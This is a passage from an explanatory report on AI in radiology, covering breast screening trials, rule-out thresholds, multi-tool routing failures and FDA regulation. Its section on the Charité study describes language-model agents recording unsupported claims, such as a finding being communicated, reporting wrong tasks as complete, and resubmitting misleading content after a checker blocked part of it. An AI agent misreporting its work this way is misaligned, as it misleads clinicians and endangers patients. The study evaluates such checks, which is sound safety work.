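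After arbitration, the AI arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers. It needed 46% fewer screen readings, counting the exams the AI could not handle, but 53% more arbitrations. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, as Warren and colleagues assume, the arrangement saves about 40% of the time.

The women's records covered more than three years after the mammogram, so the researchers could see whether the AI had flagged cancers that doctors diagnosed only later. Of 371 such cancers, the human reader or the AI flagged about 124 before arbitration. The arbitrators overruled most of the AI's early flags, so only about 31 of the cancers were still flagged afterwards, compared with 21 when both readers were human.

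Arbitrators often had good reason to overrule the AI. In 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose location was known, the AI had failed to mark the actual cancer. Arbitration also meant that 32 of every 1,000 women without cancer were recalled, instead of about 118. But it discarded most of the earlier diagnoses too, so human review does not always improve on AI.

### MASAI: AI chooses between one reader and two

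In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of almost 106,000 women, an AI score from 1 to 10 determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Radiologists also had the AI's marks to help them. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of exams went to a single reader. That averages about 1.1 readings per exam instead of 2, which fits the reported 44% fall in workload.

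*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The table shows the later results. Its detection figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and the rest come from the trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

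| | Double reading without AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening round. They are a better measure of safety than the number of cancers found, because a programme can raise its detection rate by finding cancers that would never have caused harm, whereas interval cancers have usually already caused symptoms.

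In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the true effect could be anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed. The trial therefore gives good evidence that most women can have one reader instead of two without a large rise in missed cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces missed cancers.

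The gain in sensitivity needs careful reading too. Sensitivity here is:

cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With AI, this is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 would apparently not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Radiologists would probably have found some of them at that round, when they were larger, and others may never have needed treatment. The European expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round will be a stronger test, since radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if they caught the extra ones early.

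Clinical Services Journal's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* notes that the trial's radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and that the trial did not record race or ethnicity. A less experienced single reader might rely more on a low score. Denmark's Capital Region already uses AI in routine screening. After its introduction, cancer detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and the amount of reading fell by a third, but a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes.

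### EDITH: two ways to use one reader

In November 2026, the EDITH trial began in Cambridgeshire. It will extend to 30 UK sites and nearly 700,000 women, according to Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*. The trial randomly assigns clinic days to one of three arrangements, which ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) sets out:

- Two people read the mammogram without AI.
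- One person reads it, then AI looks for cancers that the reader may have missed.
- AI rates it first. One person reads low-risk exams and two read high-risk ones, knowing the AI's rating. Exams with a very high score always go to arbitration.

A person reads every mammogram in all three. EDITH therefore tests the use of one reader, and it will not show whether any exam can go without a human reader.

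The two AI arrangements differ in whether the reader knows the AI's opinion, and the trial could show how much that matters at scale. In the experiments on automation bias, experienced screening readers found fewer cancers when the AI had not marked them. A single reader who knows that the AI rated an exam low-risk faces the same risk, with no second reader to catch a missed cancer, although MASAI's results suggest that any harm is small.

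The researchers are looking for at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. They will compare interval cancers only after three years of follow-up. Each site uses one AI product, chosen at random, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that five products would be tested. Testing several products addresses a weakness of MASAI, which tested one product in one country. If the AI cannot read a mammogram, because of implants for instance, two people read it, but the researchers still count the woman in her assigned group so that the results reflect what a real programme would get.

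Women who do not want AI can opt out. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) warns that if they do so after the appointment, AI may already have been used.

### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

In the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, AI classified mammograms as low, intermediate or high risk. Under the AI strategy, no one read the low-risk mammograms, and two radiologists read the others with AI support. But all 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so none of them depended on the AI alone, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* from ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software.

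An AI strategy that left some mammograms unread by radiologists cut human reading by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000, according to cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*. Recalls rose by 14.8%, exceeding the trial's limit. All of those recalls came from exams that radiologists read, since an unread mammogram can't lead to a recall. With tomosynthesis, a type of mammogram that shows the breast in thin slices, both detection and recalls stayed about the same.

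AI can raise the total number of cancers found while still tagging some exams with cancer as normal. In PRAIM, radiologists using AI found 20 cancers among the 154,891 exams that it had tagged normal. If no one had read those exams, the programme would have missed all 20, but it would still have gained the 204 cancers found after alerts, which were in different women. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that detection would then have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%.

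Finding those 20 cancers took 1,905 recalls, or about 95 per cancer, compared with about 7 per cancer across all the exams read with AI. This is a serious argument for leaving such exams unread, because many healthy women go through further tests for each cancer found.

PRAIM also hints that a normal tag may make radiologists read an exam less thoroughly. Radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged exams when at least one of them used the AI software, and 0.23 when neither did. But the numbers are small (20 and 25 cancers), and radiologists who saw something worrying in a tagged exam may have moved it to their usual viewer. If the tag does make reading less thorough, keeping a human reader for these exams protects patients less than a programme might expect.

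None of these figures include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. When no one reads an exam, only interval cancers can show whether the AI missed something, and neither PRAIM nor AITIC has reported them yet. The evidence for using one reader is therefore stronger than the evidence for using none.

### Why 99.7% correct does not settle the matter

Suppose a hospital runs a rule-out tool on 100,000 exams, 10% of which show an actionable finding, meaning one that someone should follow up or treat. The tool has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 40%.

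| | Exams | Sent to a radiologist | Cleared by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an actionable finding | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 |
| Without one | 90,000 | 54,000 | 36,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 63,900 | 36,100 |

The tool removes more than a third of the reading, and 99.7% of the exams it clears are normal. That percentage depends largely on how rare the disease is. If the tool cleared exams at random, 90% of them would still be normal. In a breast screening programme where 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, 99.4% of randomly cleared exams would be normal.

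The percentage also doesn't reflect what was missed in the 100 patients. A hospital could accept 100 missed findings if they were small, slow-growing nodules but not if they were collapsed lungs.

Most importantly, it leaves out what radiologists would have done with the same exams. Reading them would not have caught all 100 findings. The harm of leaving them unread is:

extra missed findings = findings in cleared exams × share that radiologists would have caught

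If radiologists would have caught 80 of the patients the tool missed, those 80 lose a diagnosis because of the tool. If the findings are so faint that radiologists would have caught only 20, then 20 patients lose a diagnosis.

Comparing the tool's misses with the radiologists' overall miss rate can make the tool look safer than it is. Suppose radiologists miss findings on 5% of the 10,000 exams that have them, or 500, while the tool wrongly clears only 100. Radiologists would still read the other 9,900 and miss findings on 495 of them, so the total with the tool would be 595, which is 95 more than without it. The 5% rate also may not apply to the 100 wrongly cleared exams, because the software failed on them, and some will be just as hard for people while others will be obvious.

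The calculation should also include the benefits. If radiologists would have raised false alarms on 2% of the 36,000 normal exams, the tool spares 720 patients unnecessary follow-up. At two minutes an exam, it also frees about 1,200 hours. If radiologists used that time to read the remaining exams more carefully and their miss rate on those exams fell from 5% to 4%, they would catch 99 more findings, about as many as the tool had lost. A department with a backlog might instead use the hours to report more exams, which would shorten waits.

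A hospital can measure the extra misses by running the tool in shadow mode, where radiologists read every exam as usual without seeing its output. Experts then review the exams the tool cleared and check later diagnoses to determine which contained a finding. The original reports are not enough, because an exam with a finding that both the tool and the radiologist missed would count as correctly cleared.

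### Normal chest X-ray reports without a radiologist

Chest X-rays are the obvious candidate outside breast screening, because hospitals take many of them and a large share are normal. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, software that issues a final report on X-rays in which it finds nothing abnormal. The mark allows Oxipit to sell ChestLink in the European Union, but it does not show how many hospitals let the software report without a radiologist. The US device categories described in the first section leave little room for such a product.

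*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reviewed studies of software that sorts X-rays in this way. On average, the software could clear 42.3% of exams, but the share ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%, largely because some studies used groups with an unusually high risk of disease. In a study of more than half a million X-rays from real practice, the share was 54.8%.

The software's average sensitivity was 97.8% (95% confidence interval 94.8% to 99.1%). In the worked example, that would mean 220 wrongly cleared exams instead of 100, or 520 at the lower end of the interval. The review gives radiologists' sensitivity as 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on experience and the type of disease. Because the two sensitivities were measured on different exams, the software's higher figure cannot show what radiologists would have found among the exams it cleared.

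The LungIMPACT trial comes closer to the right comparison. Among patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, the software classed 55 X-rays as normal, while the human reports called 86 normal. But for 22 of the software's 55, the human report noted an abnormality. These 22 patients would have received a normal report if no one had read the X-rays that the software called normal.

These numbers probably overstate the danger of a purpose-built rule-out tool, whose developers would set it to clear fewer exams. The abnormality in some of the 22 reports may also have been unrelated to the cancer. Still, the numbers show that a radiologist can find abnormalities on exams that the software classifies as normal.

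### Should hospitals remove the human reader?

#### Shortages and delay

Warren and colleagues put the UK's shortfall of radiologists at 30% and cite a forecast of 40% by 2028. Where exams go unread for weeks, a patient's alternative to an AI result may be no result for some time.

Rule-out also shortens the wait for every patient left in the queue, while triage only shifts waiting from some patients to others. On the busy list from the queueing example, clearing 36% of exams would cut the average wait from 25 minutes to about 6, assuming the cleared exams would have taken as long to read as the others.

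Exams that AI tags as normal usually take less time to read than others. In PRAIM, they took 39 seconds on average and the others took 67, so leaving the 59% of exams tagged normal unread would have saved about 46% of the reading time. That is still a large saving, but a manager who plans staffing by the number of exams would overestimate it. The saving will not come soon in British breast screening. In *Real potential but not a quick fix*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the EDITH trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

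#### Human misses

Radiologists miss disease even when two of them read the same exam. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that double reading in the German breast screening programme detected 69.9% to 71.7% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. If a hospital rejects AI because it sometimes misses cancer, it is applying a standard that its own radiologists don't meet.

This is a good argument for using AI, but a weaker one for removing people. Adding AI while keeping the human readers also reduces human misses, without giving up any cancers that people would have found. Removing people is justified only if the hospital cannot afford both, or if people find so little on the exams AI clears that their time would help patients more elsewhere. With 95 recalls per cancer in PRAIM, the second condition may hold for the lowest-risk mammograms.

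#### Rare findings outside the tool's scope

A radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for pneumonia may also notice a destroyed rib or a swallowed coin. Software trained on few such images may give the X-ray a low score, but such misses would barely lower its overall sensitivity. If 10 of the 10,000 findings in the worked example were of a rare type and the tool cleared all 10, its sensitivity would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points.

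Developers can train the software to recognise normal anatomy and send anything unfamiliar to a radiologist. This helps if it works, but testing it on conditions that appear once in 10,000 exams would require a very large study. A hospital can also limit rule-out to exams with a narrow purpose. Breast screening is mainly used to look for cancer in women without symptoms, which is one reason it is a better place to start than the emergency department.

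#### No later check

Rule-out is the only placement in which no one looks at the image after the software has acted. If the tool clears an exam by mistake, the error may be found only when the patient returns with symptoms.

Hospitals rarely re-read exams that a single radiologist has called normal, so supporters can fairly argue that one patient is no worse protected when software makes that call. But a software fault affects every similar exam at every hospital using the same version. It may also falsely reassure the same patient twice, whereas a second radiologist may catch at the next visit what the first overlooked.

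#### Changing patients and equipment

A tool's accuracy can change when the patients or the scanners do. In the Scottish study, the AI recommended recall for 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same site with the same threshold. de Vries and colleagues suggest natural variation or an update to the mammography machines as possible reasons. The manufacturer had advised recalibrating the AI first, but the team lacked the time and the approvals. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem with Google's system, which needed a new threshold when 12 NHS sites ran it on live exams without using the results.

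Hospitals can notice and adjust to such shifts when the number of exams the AI flags changes, since they can count those exams the same day. Both teams noticed this kind of change. But a rise in the number of cancers the AI clears could go unnoticed for years.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which covers studies up to 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. AITIC has since strengthened the case for leaving mammograms unread, but until it has data on interval cancers, the paper's conclusion still seems right for breast screening. That conclusion applies even more strongly to chest X-rays, where there are many more kinds of findings to miss.

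### Overseeing a threshold instead of an exam

When no one reads the cleared exams, the main clinical decision is where to set the threshold. An early study, *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, estimated that if radiologists skipped exams that the AI scored 1 or 2 out of 10, they would read 17% fewer exams and miss 1% of the cancers. If they skipped everything scored up to 5, they would read 47% fewer and miss 7%. Newer software does better. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation with about 70% less reading and 2.7% of screen-detected cancers missed. A committee that sets a threshold still accepts in advance that the programme will miss a certain number of cancers, which is different from a radiologist overlooking one woman's cancer by mistake.

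The committee has to revisit its choice whenever the software changes. A study that compared versions of one product on Norwegian data found that an older version gave its highest score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers and a newer version to 93.5%. The same cut-off would therefore send a different group of women to double reading after an update. The manufacturer of the AI used in PRAIM updated its models three times during the study.

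Re-reading a random sample of cleared exams, instead of all of them, is a weak check when disease is rare. If radiologists re-read 5% of the 36,100 cleared exams in the worked example, they would read about 1,800 and could expect 5 missed findings. If the tool started missing twice as many findings, they could expect 10, and chance could hide much of that difference. The problem is worse in breast screening. PRAIM's radiologists found 45 cancers among all 262,055 exams tagged normal, so a 5% sample would have about two cancers in more than 13,000 exams.

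When a woman is diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds, reviewers can check whether the AI cleared her last mammogram and whether the cancer was visible on it. Reviewing these known cancers uses reviewers' time far better than random sampling, but the results come two or three years late, and by then the software may have cleared hundreds of thousands more exams. A programme needs both random sampling and reviews of known cancers, along with the faster warning signs covered later under monitoring.

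Using fewer readers also requires having backup readers for when the AI fails. In the Scottish study, an old software fault kept 29% of women's images from reaching the AI, and the AI could not read 10% of those it did receive. Every woman still got a result because two people were reading every mammogram. A programme that had already reduced its readers would have had to find more at short notice or delay reading the mammograms.

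## What happens when several AI tools handle one exam?

A chest CT may go to one tool that looks for lung clots, another that measures nodules and a third that looks for broken ribs. Drafting software may then turn their results into text. Each tool relies on other software to send it the right images and to deliver its result before the radiologist signs the report. Radiologists rarely see these steps, so when a step fails, the exam can look as if the AI found nothing.

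### How images reach the tools

Scanners save images in DICOM, the standard format for storing medical images and sending them between systems. Each file's header has labelled fields, called tags, that record details such as the type of scan, the exam description and the slice thickness. A router compares these tags with rules the department has set. In an example from *Implementation and prospective real-time evaluation of a generalized system for in-clinic deployment*, the router sends an X-ray to a hip fracture tool if its description reads "PELVIS" and it comes from one of the chosen scanners.

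A department with many AI tools may use orchestration software to decide which tools analyse which images and to return the results. These platforms connect a hospital's imaging systems to a range of AI products (*Clinical AI in Radiology*). *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* (Chatterjee, Duda and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the University of Pennsylvania built and tested with a fatty liver tool. When a technologist marks an abdominal CT as complete, the image archive checks its billing code and the PACS sends suitable images to a cloud server. There, the orchestrator confirms that the scan used no contrast dye and that the slice thickness is suitable, then runs the tool. Outlines of the liver and spleen go to the PACS for the radiologist to check, and the measurements go to the reporting software. The process took 2.8 minutes on average.

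These connections are easier to build if all products describe tasks and results in the same way. Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), which writes specifications for connecting health software, has published two, called profiles, that cover this chain. In IHE's *AI Workflow for Imaging (AIW-I)* (2020), one system requests an analysis, a manager assigns it to a tool, and other systems can subscribe to updates on its progress. IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022) sets out how a tool should encode its findings so that any compatible viewer can display them. According to IHE's *AI Results* web page, both profiles are still in trial implementation, so a department cannot assume that a product supports them.

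### When no result appears

A silent failure occurs when a tool produces no result and nothing alerts the radiologist. Over 60 days, Chatterjee and colleagues counted how many exams got through each step.

| Step | CT exams |
|---|---|
| Billing code suggested that the exam was eligible | 3,178 |
| Images reached the AI server | 2,697 |
| Images met the technical criteria, and the tool analysed them | 991 |
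| Results reached the PACS and the reporting software | 784 |

Only a quarter of the potentially eligible exams ended with a result. The largest loss came from the orchestrator, which deliberately rejected 1,706 exams because their slices had unsuitable or uneven thickness. But another 481 exams never reached the server, and network errors wiped out batches of finished results, 207 in total.

The stakes were low, and a radiologist who wanted the liver measurement would presumably notice an empty field in the report. But on a triage worklist, an exam that the tool never analysed looks the same as one that it analysed and did not flag. By the earlier figures for the Chicago hospital, about 1 in 55 exams that the tool analysed and did not flag shows a clot, compared with 1 in 7 of those that it never received. A radiologist who reads the missing flag on an exam the tool never received as a negative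 result therefore underestimates the risk of a clot about eightfold.

A small change elsewhere in the hospital can stop an AI tool from working. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 algorithms that it built itself. One of them, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, stopped running after the description of an MRI series changed and the routing rule no longer matched it. A prostate tool stopped receiving images after changes to the technical architecture. A third tool, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, often failed on the large, thin-slice images from new CT scanners, in many cases after running for more than an hour. The team changed the routing rules to exclude such images, which ended the long waits, but the excluded exams get no result until a new model is ready.

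Before systematic monitoring began in 2024, Mayo's radiologists were often the ones who reported missing results. They could do this because they expected an outline or a measurement. A radiologist has no reason to expect a triage flag on any particular exam.

Hardware failures can also interrupt an AI tool. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one tool on emergency X-rays at a hospital in Taipei. A graphics processor was down for 14 days, so the tool did not analyse 3,610 exams in real time. Given the tool's sensitivity of 74.5% and a fracture rate of 2.8%, clinicians using it would have gone without roughly 75 correct flags. The outage affected no patients because the researchers had hidden the tool's output from clinicians.

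Even low failure rates add up across tools. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports technical failure rates of 1.9% to 5.2% for commercial brain haemorrhage tools. If ten tools each failed independently on 3% of exams, 26% of exams would lack at least one result. None of these studies measured how often a radiologist mistook a missing result for a negative one.

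Better routing would prevent some failures. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from five radiology societies, warns that series names vary and headers may be incomplete. It suggests using image-recognition AI to identify the body part and whether the patient received contrast dye. Routing would then depend less on what staff call a series, but the routing AI could also send an exam to the wrong tool.

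Departments can also make failures visible. Under the AIR profile, a tool that finds no clot records that as a result, so the radiologist can tell a negative exam from one the tool never analysed. IHE leaves failed and unattempted analyses to the workflow records. Systems usually do not keep these records for long, and the radiologist sees them only if another system displays them. Results can also arrive after the radiologist has finished reading. AIR does not specify a signal that all expected results are in, so an empty screen may mean only that a tool is still running.

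### False alarms from ten tools

Suppose ten tools, each with a specificity of 95%, analyse an exam that shows none of the conditions they look for. If their errors are independent:

chance of at least one false flag = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If each tool has a specificity of 95% and the tools err independently, the chance of at least one false positive on an exam with none of the target findings is 23% with five tools and 64% with twenty. To keep that chance at 5% with ten tools, each would need a specificity of about 99.5%.

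Real tools are unlikely to be fully independent, since a blurred scan may cause false alarms in several at once. If all ten always made false alarms on the same exams, only 5% of exams would have any, but each of those would have ten. If their false alarms never coincided, 50% of exams would have one. Either way, 1,000 such exams would produce about 500 false alarms. If each took 74 seconds to dismiss, the extra time in the brain haemorrhage study cited earlier, radiologists would spend about ten hours on them.

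A specificity of 95% is realistic. The review of brain haemorrhage tools gives false-positive rates of 3.2% to 8.3%. In the rib fracture study by Huang and colleagues, the specificity was 93.3%, and 1,357 of 1,788 flags were false. More tools also find more disease, so a rise in false flags does not by itself justify removing a tool. But a department has to judge a new tool by the flags it adds to those radiologists already handle.

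Correct results can pile up too. IHE describes a chest CT on which two tools produce 43 separate results, most of them measurements of eight nodules. Its remedy is a "result tree", which shows the overall nodule score and the pneumonia finding first and lets the radiologist open the details. Long lists of results can also lead to mix-ups. At Mayo, the way the viewer listed results led a new user to repeatedly respond to body composition results when they meant to respond to those from a kidney stone tool. Such responses can let a result into the patient's record.

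### One result shown three times

Several systems can use the same AI result. The viewer displays it as a mark, the worklist software uses it to raise the exam's priority, and the reporting software adds it to the draft report. For the patient with the suspected lung clot, the radiologist finds the exam at the top of the list, a box around a dark gap in an artery, and a sentence describing an embolism. All three come from the same calculation, although they look like separate pieces of evidence.

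Treating the mark, the flag and the sentence as separate evidence would repeat the double counting in the earlier pneumonia example. If 10% of similar patients have a clot and the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, one positive result raises the probability of a clot to 50%. Counting that result three times would raise it to 99%, even though the flag and the sentence add no information beyond the mark.

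When the detection tool misses a clot, the error also spreads to the other tools. The exam stays low on the worklist, the clot is not marked on the images, and the draft report is negative for embolism. Software that compares the draft with the detection result finds no conflict, because both contain the same error. To catch it, the radiologist or a different model would have to examine the images afresh.

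If the radiologist finds an error, correcting the report may not correct every copy of the result, which may already have reached a research database or another tool that uses it as input. AIR does not cover how to record that a clinician has confirmed or rejected a result, though IHE calls this "really important". A newer profile, AI Result Assessment, addresses part of the problem. In the workflow that Kammerer (2025) presented for IHE Europe, the radiologist assesses the AI findings while reading, and referring doctors receive the signed-off results along with the report.

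### Agents that retrieve, draft, check and send

An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that chooses its next step, uses other programs to carry it out and adjusts to the results. Yi and colleagues describe a Mayo design in which nine agents handle trauma scans, from choosing the protocol to drafting the report and alerting clinicians. In one example, an agent detects bleeding in the brain, retrieves the patient's blood-clotting tests, finds an abnormal value and adds a neurosurgery recommendation to the report. A detection tool cannot do this, and a busy radiologist might not look up the tests. But the design is a proof of concept that no one has tested prospectively.

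In 45% of the clinical multi-agent studies that Yi and colleagues cite, each agent worked from the previous one's output. An agent that drafts from a list of findings cannot detect errors in the list unless it goes back to the images or records. Having agents check one another may help. In controlled experiments on synthetic or curated cases, cross-checking combined with retrieval of source documents cut the share of outputs with invented content from 8–15% to almost none. But checking agents also raise false alarms. In one system that looked for errors in reports, adding a verification step raised the share of alerts that were correct from 6.3% to 15.9%, so about five in six were still false.

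### Can software check an agent's work?

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of automatic check. The team, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, gave six language-model agents simulated records and three kinds of paperwork to do: summarising whether anyone had communicated a finding, preparing notes for a tumour board (a meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment) and updating the status of a recommended follow-up. Of the 48 invented cases, 43 also had a version with a misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

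Every agent worked under three conditions. In the first, it had only basic access permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules. For example, they checked that a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right exam, and that a claimed phone call had a record. The third kept those rules and added a separate language model, which checked each proposed entry against the sources for overstated certainty, contradictions and omissions. When a check blocked an entry, the agent could revise it up to twice.

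| | Permissions only | With rules | With rules and a language-model checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| – without a misleading document | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| – with a misleading document | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| Share of blocks that were justified | – | 36% | 32% |

A high-severity error is one that could immediately affect care, such as recording the wrong side or ruling out a clot without evidence. Together, the two checks prevented about a third of these errors. The reduction from the rules alone could be due to chance.

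The rules worked best when an agent used the wrong source. In one case, a CT showed an unexpected lung clot that nobody had communicated. According to the previous day's chest X-ray report, staff had phoned through a different finding, fluid around the lung. One agent listed the fluid as a communicated finding in the CT summary, which could have suggested that the doctor already knew about the CT result. A rule blocked the entry because the cited report belonged to another exam, and the agent then requested that someone communicate the clot.

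The rules missed content that had a genuine source but was clinically wrong. A rule can confirm that a letter exists and concerns the right patient, but not that it names the correct side. The language-model checker could compare the letter with other documents, yet it still let through misleading statements that looked well supported. Replacing it with a larger model for two of the agents did not reduce errors further, although the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The agents opened the misleading documents in 83% of cases, whether or not they went on to make a serious error, so the errors were not simply a result of overlooking those documents.

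A high-severity error remained in 24% of the tasks with at least one justified block, for example because the agent removed only the blocked claim and resubmitted the misleading content. Unnecessary blocks would also create work if people had to settle them. With both checks, there were about 11 blocks for every 10 tasks, and 7 of them were unnecessary.

Models from different developers can also make the same mistakes. Without the added checks, all six agents made a high-severity error in the same three cases. If their errors had been unrelated, this would probably not have happened in any of the 48 cases. Agreement between agents is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it looks. The choice of agent mattered more than the checks, as error rates with only permissions in place ranged from 7.3% to 27.1% across agents. The cases were synthetic, text-only and in German, so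 these rates do not predict error rates in a hospital.

### The radiologist sees only the end of the chain

A radiologist using one detection tool can compare its mark with the image beneath it. When several tools and an agent handle an exam, the radiologist oversees a chain of steps but usually sees only the final flag, mark or sentence. The screen may not show which images a tool received, whether the tool finished or which documents the agent relied on.

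A radiologist can catch a false mark by checking the scan again, but this won't reveal that an agent has falsely recorded that someone told the treating doctor about a clot. In the Charité study, 55% of the high-severity errors occurred when the agent reported its task as complete, and people have no reason to recheck a completed task. Eminovic and colleagues recommend that a person confirm before an agent closes a task, and that the software flag statements that conflict with another source.

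The viewer could show the status of the detection tools, but it would have to list only those that should have run and did not, because a radiologist cannot read ten status lines on every exam. This requires a record of which tools each exam should have gone to. If the software takes that record from the same routing rules that misdirected the exam, it will report that nothing is missing. Chatterjee and colleagues found the 481 exams that never reached their server by searching the hospital's reporting database, which did not depend on the routing.

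## What do regulators and courts expect of the radiologist?

When AI contributes to a missed diagnosis, the company that made the software, the hospital that installed it and the radiologist who signed the report may each be held responsible. Device law deals mainly with the company, while malpractice law applies after a patient has been harmed and deals mainly with the doctor and the hospital.

Whether a radiologist could have caught a software error depends on where the software acts. A patient can reasonably expect a radiologist to reject a false mark on an image, but not to find a lesion that the scanner's software removed from the image. Regulators and professional bodies do not apply this distinction consistently.

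### The petition to skip FDA review

Before selling radiology software in the United States, a company usually has to send the FDA a premarket notification, called a 510(k), showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA regulates the product, while state law largely governs how doctors practise.

In October 2025, the radiology AI company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to waive this step for many triage, detection and diagnosis tools. A company with one cleared detection or diagnosis tool could have launched others without a new 510(k), but for a new triage tool it would have needed an earlier triage clearance. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* describes the proposal as replacing new applications with studies after sale. Companies would also have supplied the software only to sites that trained their staff to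 use it.

The case for the exemption relied partly on radiologists to notice problems. The petition stated that users "readily" detect changes that could affect safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

The FDA rejected the petition on 1 April 2026. It replied that it may not be clear whether the software was right about a patient until after a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often cannot tell a true flag from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA therefore did not accept the radiologist's review as a substitute for testing the product. The experiments on automation bias support that view, since experienced readers often missed the software's errors.

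The agency also doubted that one clearance shows a company can develop the next product well. It reviewed every 510(k) it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put each one on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many came from companies with an earlier authorisation.

Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America objected that the exemption would have covered new products as well as small changes to existing ones. The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, set out conditions in case the FDA granted the exemption. These included a public summary of each product's performance and an independent national registry to compare results across hospitals.

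Some of the College's members feared that the exemption would shift responsibility for safety from the company and the regulator to hospitals and radiologists. US insurers don't pay specifically for checking that AI works locally, and small practices may have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Members also worried that courts might expect more of radiologists if the FDA did less.

The College also argued that if only qualified radiologists could use an exempted tool, studies showing that readers perform better with the tool might matter less, and the FDA could rely on the software's accuracy alone. This suggestion is harder to defend, because qualified radiologists took part in many of the experiments where AI misled readers. A test of the software alone would not reveal that readers find fewer of the cancers it leaves unmarked.

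### Planned updates and generative AI

The FDA suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans, in which the FDA agrees in advance to certain modifications and to how the company will test them. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) takes this approach for the June 2026 category of measurement software. The first product in the category, from Caption Health, estimates what fraction of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat.

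The manufacturer's labelling must include a version history, the current performance and an explanation of how users will learn about changes. If the hospital passes this information on, a radiologist is more likely to notice that familiar software behaves differently. Companies still need a 510(k) for these products. They also need one for combined detection and diagnosis software, for which a 2025 order set testing and labelling rules, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground* explains.

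These categories leave open questions about software that drafts reports. On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI, which is software that produces new text or images. In it, the agency proposes judging risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale of independence that runs from providing information, to directing the user's actions, to acting under supervision, to acting fully autonomously.

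On this scale, software that drafts a report for a radiologist to edit would probably rank well below software that issues the report itself. But how closely the radiologist checks the draft also matters, and a manufacturer cannot guarantee that. A product designed for supervised use may operate almost autonomously in a department where radiologists sign drafts after a glance.

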